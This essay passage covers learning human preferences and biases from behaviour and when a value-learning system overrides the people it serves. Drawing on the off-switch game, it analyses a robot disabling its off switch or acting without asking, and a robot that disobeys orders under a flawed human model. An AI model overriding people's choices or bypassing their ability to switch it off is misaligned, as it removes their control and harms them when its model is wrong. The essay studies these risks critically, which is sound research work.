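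People face the same difficulty when they interpret each other, yet they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They don't list all of these assumptions, but hope a small set would be enough for a learner to work out the rest from data.

They also consider looking inside the person's decision process. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls, matching his bet instead of folding. She may want money and think her cards are better than his. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that his cards are better. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But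 we would have to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

### Trying to learn biases from data

Machine learning researchers usually avoid debates about assumptions by choosing whichever model predicts best. But all five explanations in the table above predict the same turns, so they are equally accurate. This supports Christiano's point that predictive accuracy can't show which parts of a decision to keep.

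Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner could find out about biases with only a few assumptions. They began by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since people may rely on different rules of thumb for different tasks. It also doesn't exclude the negated pair, so they added one of two further assumptions:

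- **Some known goals.** The learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It learns how they plan from those tasks, then holds that planner fixed and infers their goals in the rest.
- **Near-optimality.** The person is close to optimal. The learner starts with a planner trained to imitate a perfect agent, then adjusts the planner and the goals together until they fit what the person does.

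In both methods the planner is a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The tasks were random mazes on a 14 by 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of people: an optimal planner, five biased ones, and a version of each of these six that made random slips. The biased planners included a short-sighted one and one that planned to reach a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way. Each method received 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the first also received the goals for 7,000 of them.

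The score was the reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a noisy-rational person and then held it fixed. They also replaced the network with an exact calculation for a near-optimal planner.

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes noisy-rational | Learns planner, some known goals | Learns planner, near-optimality | Exact near-optimal planner |
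|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Short-sighted, with slips | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Gives in to temptation, with slips | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the gains were modest for short-sighted people, whose limit is most like the one at the fork. Without slips, learning the planner did no better than assuming the person was optimal. With slips, it beat the noisy-rational assumption by five percentage points when the learner knew some of the goals, and by one point when it knew none.

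The exact planner did better than either learning method for all six people who made no slips, so Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network. The exact planner did badly with most of the people who made slips, though one that allowed for slips might have done better. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the loss from using one may be smaller today, but even a better network would still need the added assumptions.

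The researchers showed this by training the planner and the goals together without starting from a near-optimal planner. This version predicted people's moves in new mazes better than any other method for all 12 kinds of people. For the optimal person, it predicted 72% of moves, against 64% for the version that started from a near-optimal planner. But its inferred goals earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward, about what random goals would be expected to earn, so a researcher who chose between the methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred goals worst. The exact planner, which inferred the optimal person's goals best, predicted only 26% of their moves, partly because several moves are often equally good.

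The mazes were also an easy test, because a learner that found the most valuable square usually scored well even if it misjudged the others. In a later podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he could not formally define what it means to plan "the same way" in different environments. Any behaviour fits a single planner if that planner can include a rule such as "in this maze do one thing, in that maze do another". To exclude such rules, the experiment relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns. Simplicity helped somewhat there, even though it could not distinguish the true goals from their negation.

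### Using what psychologists know about people

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that a learner could use decades of psychological research on human planning and memory to consider only planners that resemble people, instead of every possible planner. The learner at the start of this section considered only one short-sighted and one far-sighted planner, and it reached the right answer.

Psychologists can identify these limits because they usually know, or think they know, what the people in their experiments want. If a researcher pays for correct answers and someone gets one wrong, it is reasonable to call that a mistake. In the interview, Filan describes a version of this from economics, in which researchers pay people in lottery tickets. In standard theory two tickets are worth twice as much as one, so a researcher who assumes only that people would rather have a ticket than nothing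 knows the whole reward function. This is the "some known goals" assumption of Shah and colleagues. Psychology still needs normative assumptions, but it can work with weaker ones, about what people want in a laboratory rather than what they want in life.

The learner must then assume that people have the same limits outside the laboratory. That is doubtful, since someone may plan two moves ahead in a puzzle but twenty years ahead when choosing a pension. Even strong evidence that people plan only two steps ahead in puzzles would not show whether a particular person at the fork is short-sighted or impatient.

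A more ambitious approach is to assume that people make the best use of limited thinking time. Looking only two steps ahead would then make sense as a way to save effort, whereas seeking the worst option would not. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this approach could in theory explain many biases and help a learner judge which planners are likely. They object that it seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals, an assumption they reject. Christiano similarly worries that the most likely principled answer to the question of what the human brain is optimising is reproductive success, which isn't what we want a learner to pursue. He suspects that progress in cognitive science will show that the question is not well defined.

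The objection seems strongest against evolutionary explanations of human cognitive limits. A researcher can avoid it by only measuring how far ahead someone plans in tasks with known rewards.

### Asking people, and watching how they react

It might seem easier to ask people why they chose as they did. The impatient person would say that the far prize isn't worth the walk, and the short-sighted person would say that they hadn't noticed it. Shah came to prefer such approaches. In the interview with Filan, he described a system that plans a city by reading about urban planning, surveying the future residents and checking its proposals with whoever asked for the plan. He expected much less than a fifth of the system's learning to come from watching people do the task.

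The theorem still applies if the learner asks people what they want, because a person's policy includes what they say. The person's answers are compatible with wanting the opposite of everything they ask for. The learner has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is also a normative assumption, but few would dispute it.

A bigger difficulty is that sincere answers can conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A learner that asked them before the argument would reach a different conclusion from one that asked afterwards, and either learner would need a further assumption to decide which answer counts.

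People's reactions to outcomes are another source of evidence. If someone takes the person at the fork to the far prize, a short-sighted person will presumably be delighted and an impatient one won't care. These reactions distinguish short-sightedness from impatience, which the person's turns at the forks could not do. The learner has to assume that delight is a sign that people got what they wanted, which is usually true. But the outcome has to happen first, so reactions are most useful for small decisions that people face repeatedly.

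### Is there a true preference to recover?

The replies so far assume that each person has a reward function, and ask how a learner could find it. Economists have argued about whether people have one. Standard welfare economics judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult when their choices are inconsistent. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who supports this approach, named it preference purification. It has the same structure as value learning with a limits model, since both remove the mistakes and act on what remains.

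*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises the approach with examples such as an experiment on coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various amounts of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others were given the mug and asked what price they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. The difference seems irrational, because both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with money. But it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

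Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that preference purification, the attempt to work out what people would choose if they made no reasoning errors, assumes an "inner rational agent". This agent has consistent preferences but is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so removing the shell would reveal what the person really wants. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent. They imagine Joe, who picks cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner may still find that neither cake nor fruit is better overall. If so, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, and removing every limit on Joe's thinking would not reveal a fixed preference.

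According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman regards a preference as a judgement about which option is better, given everything the person thinks relevant, so preferences, like other judgements, can be mistaken. He supports purification as a way to measure welfare but has reservations about using it to steer people's choices. Infante and colleagues reply that, by his own account, sound reasoning need not rank every pair of options. After Hausman published a comment on their paper, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. A defender of purification can also do without the inner rational agent by defining a corrected preference as the one that fits best with the person's other beliefs and aims, though this won't settle cases where two preferences fit equally well.

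Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that allows for such cases. They set aside choices made by people who couldn't attend to the options or process the information properly. Among the remaining choices, they count only preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change, and they accept that some options will be unranked. Bernheim developed this approach in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), which proposes revised premises for welfare economics that are meant to hold despite evidence that people choose inconsistently.

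This method gives the right result at the fork. The short-sighted person can't see the far prize from the first fork, so we set that choice aside and keep the one at the second. But someone has to establish that they couldn't see it, and their choices at the forks aren't enough to show this, as the impatient person demonstrates. With the mugs, neither group seems to have misunderstood the choice, so there is nothing to set aside, and the method gives no ranking between the mug and any amount of money from about $3 to $7.

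Infante and colleagues concede that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When several companies sell the same electricity at different prices, customers who overpay have presumably made an error, because cheaper is better whatever their tastes. Many failures of planning and memory are also uncontroversial mistakes. Someone who forgets a password, or uses a key on the wrong door, has the same goal before and after the failure, so a limits model has a definite goal to recover. The case for such a goal is much weaker when a person's preference depends on the wording of the options.

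For the harder cases, Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor may reasonably adjust the answers to fit a consistent model, provided nobody claims that the result is what the patient secretly preferred. A value learner that gave the mug a single price would be doing the same thing, and in choosing its model, the designers would also have chosen the price.

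## When does a wrong model of limits lead a system to override people?

Nobody can infer people's limits from their behaviour alone, so the designers of a learner have to make assumptions about those limits, and they may be wrong. The danger is greatest when the system acts on people's behalf. Overriding someone means acting against a choice they have expressed because it doesn't reflect what they want. At the first fork, it was right to override the short-sighted person, who nearly always turned left but would have loved the prize on the right. The same reasoning does harm if the person can see the prize clearly and still turns left.

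### A person who sees the prize and doesn't want it

Suppose the person at the first fork sees the whole path and values the near prize at 3 and the far prize at 1, so they turn left toward the near prize on 88% of visits. The learner wrongly assumes that the person looks only two steps ahead. It also starts with a 90% probability that the far prize is worth 10 to them, perhaps because nine out of ten people it served before loved that prize.

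A left turn by a short-sighted person reveals nothing about the far prize, so after a thousand left turns the learner is still 90% sure that going right is worth 10. It calculates the expected value of going right as 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 and takes the person right every time. The person gets 1 per visit, but would have averaged 2.76 on their own.

A learner with the same prior and the right model of the person stops almost at once. After one left turn,

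P(worth 10 | left) = (0.9 × 0.0009) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0009 + 0.1 × 0.881) ≈ 0.01.

Going right is now worth about 1.08 by its estimate, so it goes left.

We can compare this error with the one that the noisy-rational learner made earlier, when it mistook short sight for a lack of interest.

| | Person sees two steps, learner assumes they see the whole path | Person sees the whole path, learner assumes they see two steps |
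|---|---|---|
| Worth of the far prize to the person | 10 | 1 |
| What the learner does at the first fork | Goes left, as the person nearly always does | Goes right, against the person's choice |
| Person's average without the learner | 3.33 | 2.76 |
| Person's average with the learner | 3 | 1 |
| Best available result | 10 | 3 |

The learner in the middle column withholds help, and the one in the right column overrides the person. Withholding help falls further short of the best available result here, by 7 per visit compared with 2, but it leaves the person roughly as well off as before, and someone else can still tell them about the prize. Overriding leaves the person much worse off than if the system did not exist, and turning left again does not change the system's conclusion.

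They could correct the learner at the second fork, where it accepts that they can see the prize. One left turn there lowers its estimate from 90% to 1%. But many important decisions have no equivalent of the second fork. If someone refuses an operation, for example, there may be no simpler version of the choice in which the system would trust their judgement.

Making the learner less certain about the person's eyesight doesn't help much. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether they see two steps or the whole path. After the person turns left once, the learner is still 82% sure that the prize is worth 10, and it goes right. Each further left turn makes it slightly more confident that the person is short-sighted, because short-sighted people turn left 95% of the time and this person does so only 88% of the time. The evidence against short-sightedness comes from the person's accidental turns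 towards the unwanted prize, which are more frequent than a short-sighted person's would be. On average, the learner needs more than 80 visits to see enough of this evidence to stop going right. With an impatient person, who turns exactly as a short-sighted one does, it would never stop.

Average results wouldn't expose the problem either. Suppose nine people are short-sighted and would love the prize, while a tenth sees it and doesn't want it. If each passes the first fork once, the ten collect about 33 points in total on their own and 91 with the learner, even though the learner overrides the tenth person every time.

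### When a system stops asking

The learner at the fork could have asked before going right. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a system that aims only to serve a person would do so. Their robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, which may be positive or negative. It has three options:

- **Act** without giving the person a chance to intervene, for example by disabling its off switch. The person gets whatever the action is worth.
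- **Ask** by proposing the action and waiting. The person can allow it or switch the robot off, which is worth 0.
- **Switch itself off**, which is also worth 0.

If the person always judges correctly, they allow good actions and stop bad ones. Asking is then never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because the robot learns about what the person wants without giving anything up.

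For example, suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1 on average. Asking someone who never errs is worth ½ × 10 = 5. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula for a person who makes the wrong decision at some known rate. If that rate is e, the person allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so

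value of asking = ½ × (1 − e) × 10 + ½ × e × (−8) = 5 − 9e.

The robot stops asking once it believes that e exceeds 4/9, or about 44%, because 5 − 9e then falls below 1. It would still consult someone whose judgement it believed was only a little better than a coin toss.

This tolerance disappears as the robot becomes more confident about what the person wants. The table keeps the same stakes and varies the robot's probability that the action is good.

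| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Error rate above which the robot stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 − 9e | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 − 9.8e | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 − 9.98e | 0.8% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is sure of a person's preferences will override the person unless it thinks they are perfectly rational.

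A model of human limits can push the robot towards acting in two ways. It raises e by describing the person as unreliable, and it raises the robot's confidence by giving it a theory of what they really want. At the fork, going right towards the far prize is 7 better than taking the near one if the far prize is worth 10, and 2 worse if it is worth 1. A robot that is 90% sure of the 10 therefore values acting at 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 2 = 6.1. If it assumes the person is short-sighted, it expects them to agree to go right with probability 0.047 in either case. Asking is then worth only about 0.29, so it acts without asking. If it assumes the person sees the whole path, it expects them to agree nearly always when the prize is good and 12% of the time when it isn't. Asking is then worth 6.27, so the robot asks, and a person who doesn't want the prize usually says no.

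Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of asking = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

Here the advantage is how much asking improves on the better of acting and switching off. S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to them rises, and C is the probability that they decide against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of learning from the person, and the second is the loss from their interference if it had nothing to do with what they want. If their decision doesn't depend on the action's value, the robot learns nothing about that value from it, so S is zero and asking can't have an advantage. The learner at the fork treats the choices of someone it believes can't see the prize as uninformative in the same way.

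Sometimes a system is right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They add that their argument concerns limited reasoning and clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. The robot in their model can make this distinction only if it estimates the passenger's reasoning correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong estimate to future work.

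Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to ask but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

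Later versions of the off-switch game keep the main conclusion. Wängberg and colleagues treat the game as a potential conflict, because the robot and the person can disagree about what is good for the person even when the robot's only goal is to benefit them. They model an irrational person as someone who sometimes aims for the worst outcome, which is mathematically workable but psychologically unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use a more realistic person who has trouble telling similar options apart, such as two risottos with slightly different amounts of butter. The person first reveals some preferences, and the system learns from them before deciding whether to ask. Benavoli and colleagues again find that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

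### Should a robot follow orders?

The off-switch game involves a single decision, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them. At each step the person orders one of several actions, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both have the same reward function, a weighted sum of an action's features, but only the person knows the weights. The person is noisily rational, so they usually order good actions but sometimes make mistakes. For simplicity, the robot's action at one step doesn't affect the next.

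Milli and colleagues compare a blindly obedient robot with one that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. They define the autonomy advantage as

autonomy advantage = expected reward of the robot's action − expected reward of the ordered action.

A robot that obeys every order does exactly as well as the person's own decisions. To do better, it must sometimes disobey.

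"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that with a correct model, the optimal robot acts on the average of the reward weights it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Since it could always choose to obey, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. The paper also proves that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person never errs, the robot can discard any weights under which one of their orders was not the best action. All the remaining weights favour the latest order, so their average does too. If the person does err, the robot eventually learns the true weights and follows only the orders that are best.

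The robot's long-run advantage is larger when the person is less reliable, because there are more mistakes to correct. But the robot also learns less about the weights from an unreliable person's orders, so it takes longer to reach that advantage.

All of this assumes a correct model. Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is wrong, and wrote that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret."

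#### The wrong level of noise

The effect of assuming the wrong β depends on how the robot estimates the weights. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable and ignores any prior. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every value, so a robot that uses this method and assumes twice the true β infers weights half as large. Halving every weight doesn't change which action is best, so the robot behaves as it would with the correct β.

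The optimal robot doesn't have this protection because it combines the orders with a prior, and β determines how much the orders count relative to that prior. The maximum-likelihood robot is also more cautious at the start, since it follows the first order whenever any other robot that acts on estimated weights would.

This result covers only cases where the robot assumes the wrong amount of noise in people's choices. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational, and short sight is a different kind of limit from noise. The result also requires that the robot be free to scale all its weights up or down together, which the learner at the fork can't do because it knows that the near prize is worth exactly 3.

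#### Missing features

The robot may also lack a concept of something the person cares about. For example, a coffee machine might represent only the strength of each drink and model people as wanting either more strength or less. When someone orders a medium, the machine treats the order as a mistake, because no weight on strength makes medium better than both the weakest and the strongest coffee. The person actually has a favourite strength, which the machine cannot represent.

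Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten possible actions and a true reward function with ten features. A robot that lacked some features disobeyed more than it should have, and it could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary, but it still beat the blindly obedient robot. They conclude that it is much safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

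They also propose a trial period that can detect the problem:

1. The robot obeys every order for a fixed number of steps. The simulations used ten.
2. For each of these orders, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were the only one it had ever seen. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always agree.
3. If it agrees much less often than that, it is probably missing something and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate.

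In the simulations, a robot with this trial period did better than an ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing.

The test wouldn't work for a learner that models short sight, because such a learner is meant to disagree with people at places like the first fork. With its 90% prior, it would rightly disagree with about 95% of a short-sighted person's turns and wrongly disagree with about 88% of a far-sighted person's. Ten visits are too few to tell those rates apart. Applying the test would keep both learners obedient, which would remove the risk but also deny the short-sighted person the help.

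Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience until then.

### Misreading everyday behaviour

A learner can misread people by overlooking a quite ordinary limit. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who goes to a café and finds it closed. If a learner assumes that the person knew the opening hours, it will infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, if it wrongly assumes that someone could have done something, it may conclude that they strongly preferred not to.

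In another of their examples, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want one of its side effects. An assistant that assumes they believe it works might throw the drug away. That would suit someone who did believe it but override someone who wanted the side effect.

Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. They ran two learners on her behaviour and set the unpleasantness of the work at 1. One learner assumed that Alice plans optimally apart from random noise, and estimated how noisy she was. After she had put the task off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing the paper being worth less than 1 to her, because a perfectly rational person who cared would have done it on the first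 day. When she finally did the work, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of the paper's value returned to roughly where it had started.

The other learner allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, a common explanation for procrastination. It never became confident that she didn't care. On day six, an assistant based on the simpler learner might have cancelled the time she had set aside for the paper.

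Predictive accuracy is a poor guard against such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that models the goal could reach 100%, but small errors in modelling the plan might bring it below 99%, and a developer choosing by accuracy would then keep the wrong learner. If a shortcut to the goal became available, that learner would predict that the person would ignore it. Behavioural records are often incomplete, which makes the problem worse. An internet company may have data on a student reading course notes every night but none on the exam the student was working towards.

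Steinhardt and Evans also discuss Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. A learner that concludes Bob values smoking will predict his behaviour accurately in almost any situation, so more data won't change that conclusion. They would still expect an assistant not to promote the habit, for instance by offering him cigarettes at random moments. They say this restraint isn't paternalism, because the assistant isn't imposing someone else's values on Bob.

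But people decide whether Bob really values smoking by drawing on their experience of addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily write this down as formal assumptions. Not offering Bob cigarettes also leaves the choice to him even if the theory about him is wrong, whereas hiding the ones he has bought overrides him, which is justified only if the theory is right and he would want to be stopped.

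### How much harm does a small error do?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a learner with a nearly correct model infers nearly correct goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question for maximum-likelihood learners in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the model's error by its divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the average, over the person's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's true probability to the probability the model gives it. A perfect model has a divergence of zero.

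Hong and colleagues first show that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small divergence between the model and the person's behavior can come with a huge error in the inferred reward. For any model and any set of observations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but wants something very different. This person is slightly more likely than the model predicts to take the exact actions that the learner observed. These increases in probability cover such narrow ranges of actions that they barely affect the divergence, but they make the data fit the wrong reward. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

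Their second result gives a limit on the damage:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence.

The limit holds if the model and the real person both respond to rewards in a sufficiently regular way. The positive number c measures how strongly they respond. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone choose vanilla less often, making chocolate even more rewarding must not make them choose vanilla more often. Hong and colleagues found a simple maze in which a sensible person violates this condition, because going up is their best move when the unknown reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

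They also work out how far the divergence can go for particular biases. If a person discounts future rewards by a factor γ<sub>p</sub> per step and the learner assumes γ<sub>a</sub>, then

divergence ≤ 2 × A × R × |γ<sub>a</sub> − γ<sub>p</sub>| ÷ ((1 − γ<sub>a</sub>)(1 − γ<sub>p</sub>)),

where A is the number of possible actions and R is the largest possible reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the limit is 50. That is far too loose to reassure anyone about a particular learner. Even a model that gave every choice the person made a probability of only 1% would have a divergence of at most 4.6. The formula is useful mainly because it shows that the error disappears as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one.

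The experiments were more encouraging, because small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control over random events, or who were still learning the task. They used small mazes and versions of Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the earlier study by Reddy and colleagues.

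Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten real people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play to the imitated human play, the learner's error in locating the landing pad shrank, and no small modelling error produced a terrible result. But the learner had to infer only one number, the pad's position, and the "person" was an average of ten players. Hong and colleagues also assume that the right model would lead to a unique reward function, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

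This guarantee doesn't cover the learner that overrides people at the first fork. In its model, the person's choices don't depend on the value of the far prize, so no positive c exists. If the prize is worth 1 and the person sees the whole path, the divergence between the person and the short-sighted model is only 0.04 per visit, although the learner values the prize at 9.1. In the reverse case, where a short-sighted person would value the prize at 10 and the learner assumes that they can see it, the divergence is 6.5. A developer who knew the true values would immediately notice the model that withholds help, but would need a lot of data to notice the one that overrides.

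### Discounting feedback that looks biased

Some researchers already propose treating certain human choices as less trustworthy when they train language models. In May 2026, researchers at Oxford and Brown universities described a method of this kind in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Instead of giving every judgement between two responses the same β, the method has a second language model act as a judge and estimate the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

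β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(k × (D − t))),

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. For example, if t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. With a β that low, even someone who strongly preferred one response would be expected to choose almost at random, so their choice has almost no influence on the reward function.

The judge considers both the question and the person's response. One test question in this field describes Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. People have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Someone who chooses the first keeps a high β, and the method treats that choice as especially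 useful.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases, with 29 biases covered in their larger dataset. They paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated feedback in which the biased answer won three times out of four. Before training on this feedback, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered this to 1.8%, while training with the varying β raised it to 67.6%. When the biased answer won five times out of six, the model gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time with the fixed β and 53.5% with the varying one.

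The gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most one point higher. The researchers had already used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge, reversing its verdicts on biases it tended to get backwards.

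They acknowledge that letting a language model decide what is true despite people's explicit feedback risks paternalism. They defend the approach by saying that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the Linda question, which has a right answer whatever anyone prefers, but less convincing for the students who wanted about $7 to sell their mugs. A language model with information about the experiment would probably flag their answers as biased, but nobody can say which price was the mistake.

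A β close to zero, like the assumption of short sight at the first fork, stops the person's choice from counting as evidence of what they want. The method doesn't reverse the choice, but the reward function still has to score the two responses, and it will do so using the choices that the judge accepted. If the judge mistakes an unusual preference for a bias, the trained model will follow everyone else's preferences instead. The experiments could not measure how often this would happen, because every question had a correct answer and the researchers simulated all the choices.

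## Can an assistant supply the missing computation and leave the choice to the person?

The short-sighted person at the first fork turns left because they can't see the far prize. A system can tell them the prize is there and let them choose, so it doesn't have to decide for them whether they would want it.

Suppose an assistant knows the layout of the path and thinks the far prize is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1 to the person. Once the assistant points out the prize, the person chooses like someone who sees the whole path. If the prize is worth 10, they go right on 99.9% of visits and average 9.99. If it is worth 1, they go left on 88% of visits and average 2.76.

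| What the assistant does at the first fork | Far prize worth 10 | Far prize worth 1 | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 3.33 | 2.91 | 3.1 |
| Takes the person right | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Points out the far prize and lets the person choose | 9.99 | 2.76 | 6.4 |
| Best possible result | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |

Advice does best because the person knows how much they like the prize and the assistant doesn't. Taking them right would give a better result only if the assistant were more than 99.6% sure that the prize was worth 10. Pointing out a poor prize loses only about 0.14 per visit, because the person can then choose it by mistake.

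Advice also makes a wrong model of the person much less dangerous. In the last section, a learner that mistook a far-sighted person for a short-sighted one left them with 1 per visit. An assistant that made the same mistake would tell them about a prize they had already seen, and they would go on earning 2.76. An impatient person, who gets nothing from prizes more than two steps away, would hear about the far prize and still turn left 95% of the time. The assistant can help without first working out whether someone is short-sighted or impatient.

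The assistant also learns more, because when the person knows about the far prize, a turn at the first fork is as informative as a turn at the second.

An assistant that makes the opposite error, wrongly thinking the person sees the whole path, has no reason to mention the prize, so the person keeps missing it. Most real decisions have far too many consequences to list, so to choose what to mention, the assistant needs at least a rough idea of what people overlook.

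The figure of 6.4 also assumes that the person takes in what they are shown without effort and judges it as reliably as something they had noticed themselves.

### Advice that the person can refuse

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, developed a method they call AI-advised decision-making. It is meant for problems that a person hasn't faced before, such as designing a house for a new client. The person can't state their goals precisely and may be unaware of their own biases, so the assistant has to infer both while it helps:

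1. The assistant starts with a probability for each combination of goals and biases that it considers possible.
2. It makes a suggestion of the form "have you considered doing this?" To choose one, it simulates how people with different goals and biases would react. It takes into account both the results and how much it would learn from the reaction.
3. The person thinks of the best option they can, compares it with the suggestion, and acts.
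4. The assistant sees what the person did and updates its probabilities.
5. It makes a new suggestion for the new situation.

In step 3, the person drops their own idea for the suggestion with probability

P(switch) = exp(β<sub>2</sub> × gain) ÷ (1 + exp(β<sub>2</sub> × gain)),

where the gain is how much better the suggestion looks to them. This is noisy rationality with two options. Comparing two options is easier than finding a good one among many, so β<sub>2</sub> is higher than the β for thinking of an option, ten times higher in one experiment. The method relies on people judging better than they produce.

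The person judges the gain from a suggestion with the same limits that shaped their own idea. If an assistant just asked "have you considered going right?", the person at the first fork would look two steps to the right, see nothing and turn left. To get from 3.1 to 6.4, the assistant has to show them the prize. De Peuter and Kaski mention that advice could include visualisations or other information to convince people, but they tested only plain suggestions.

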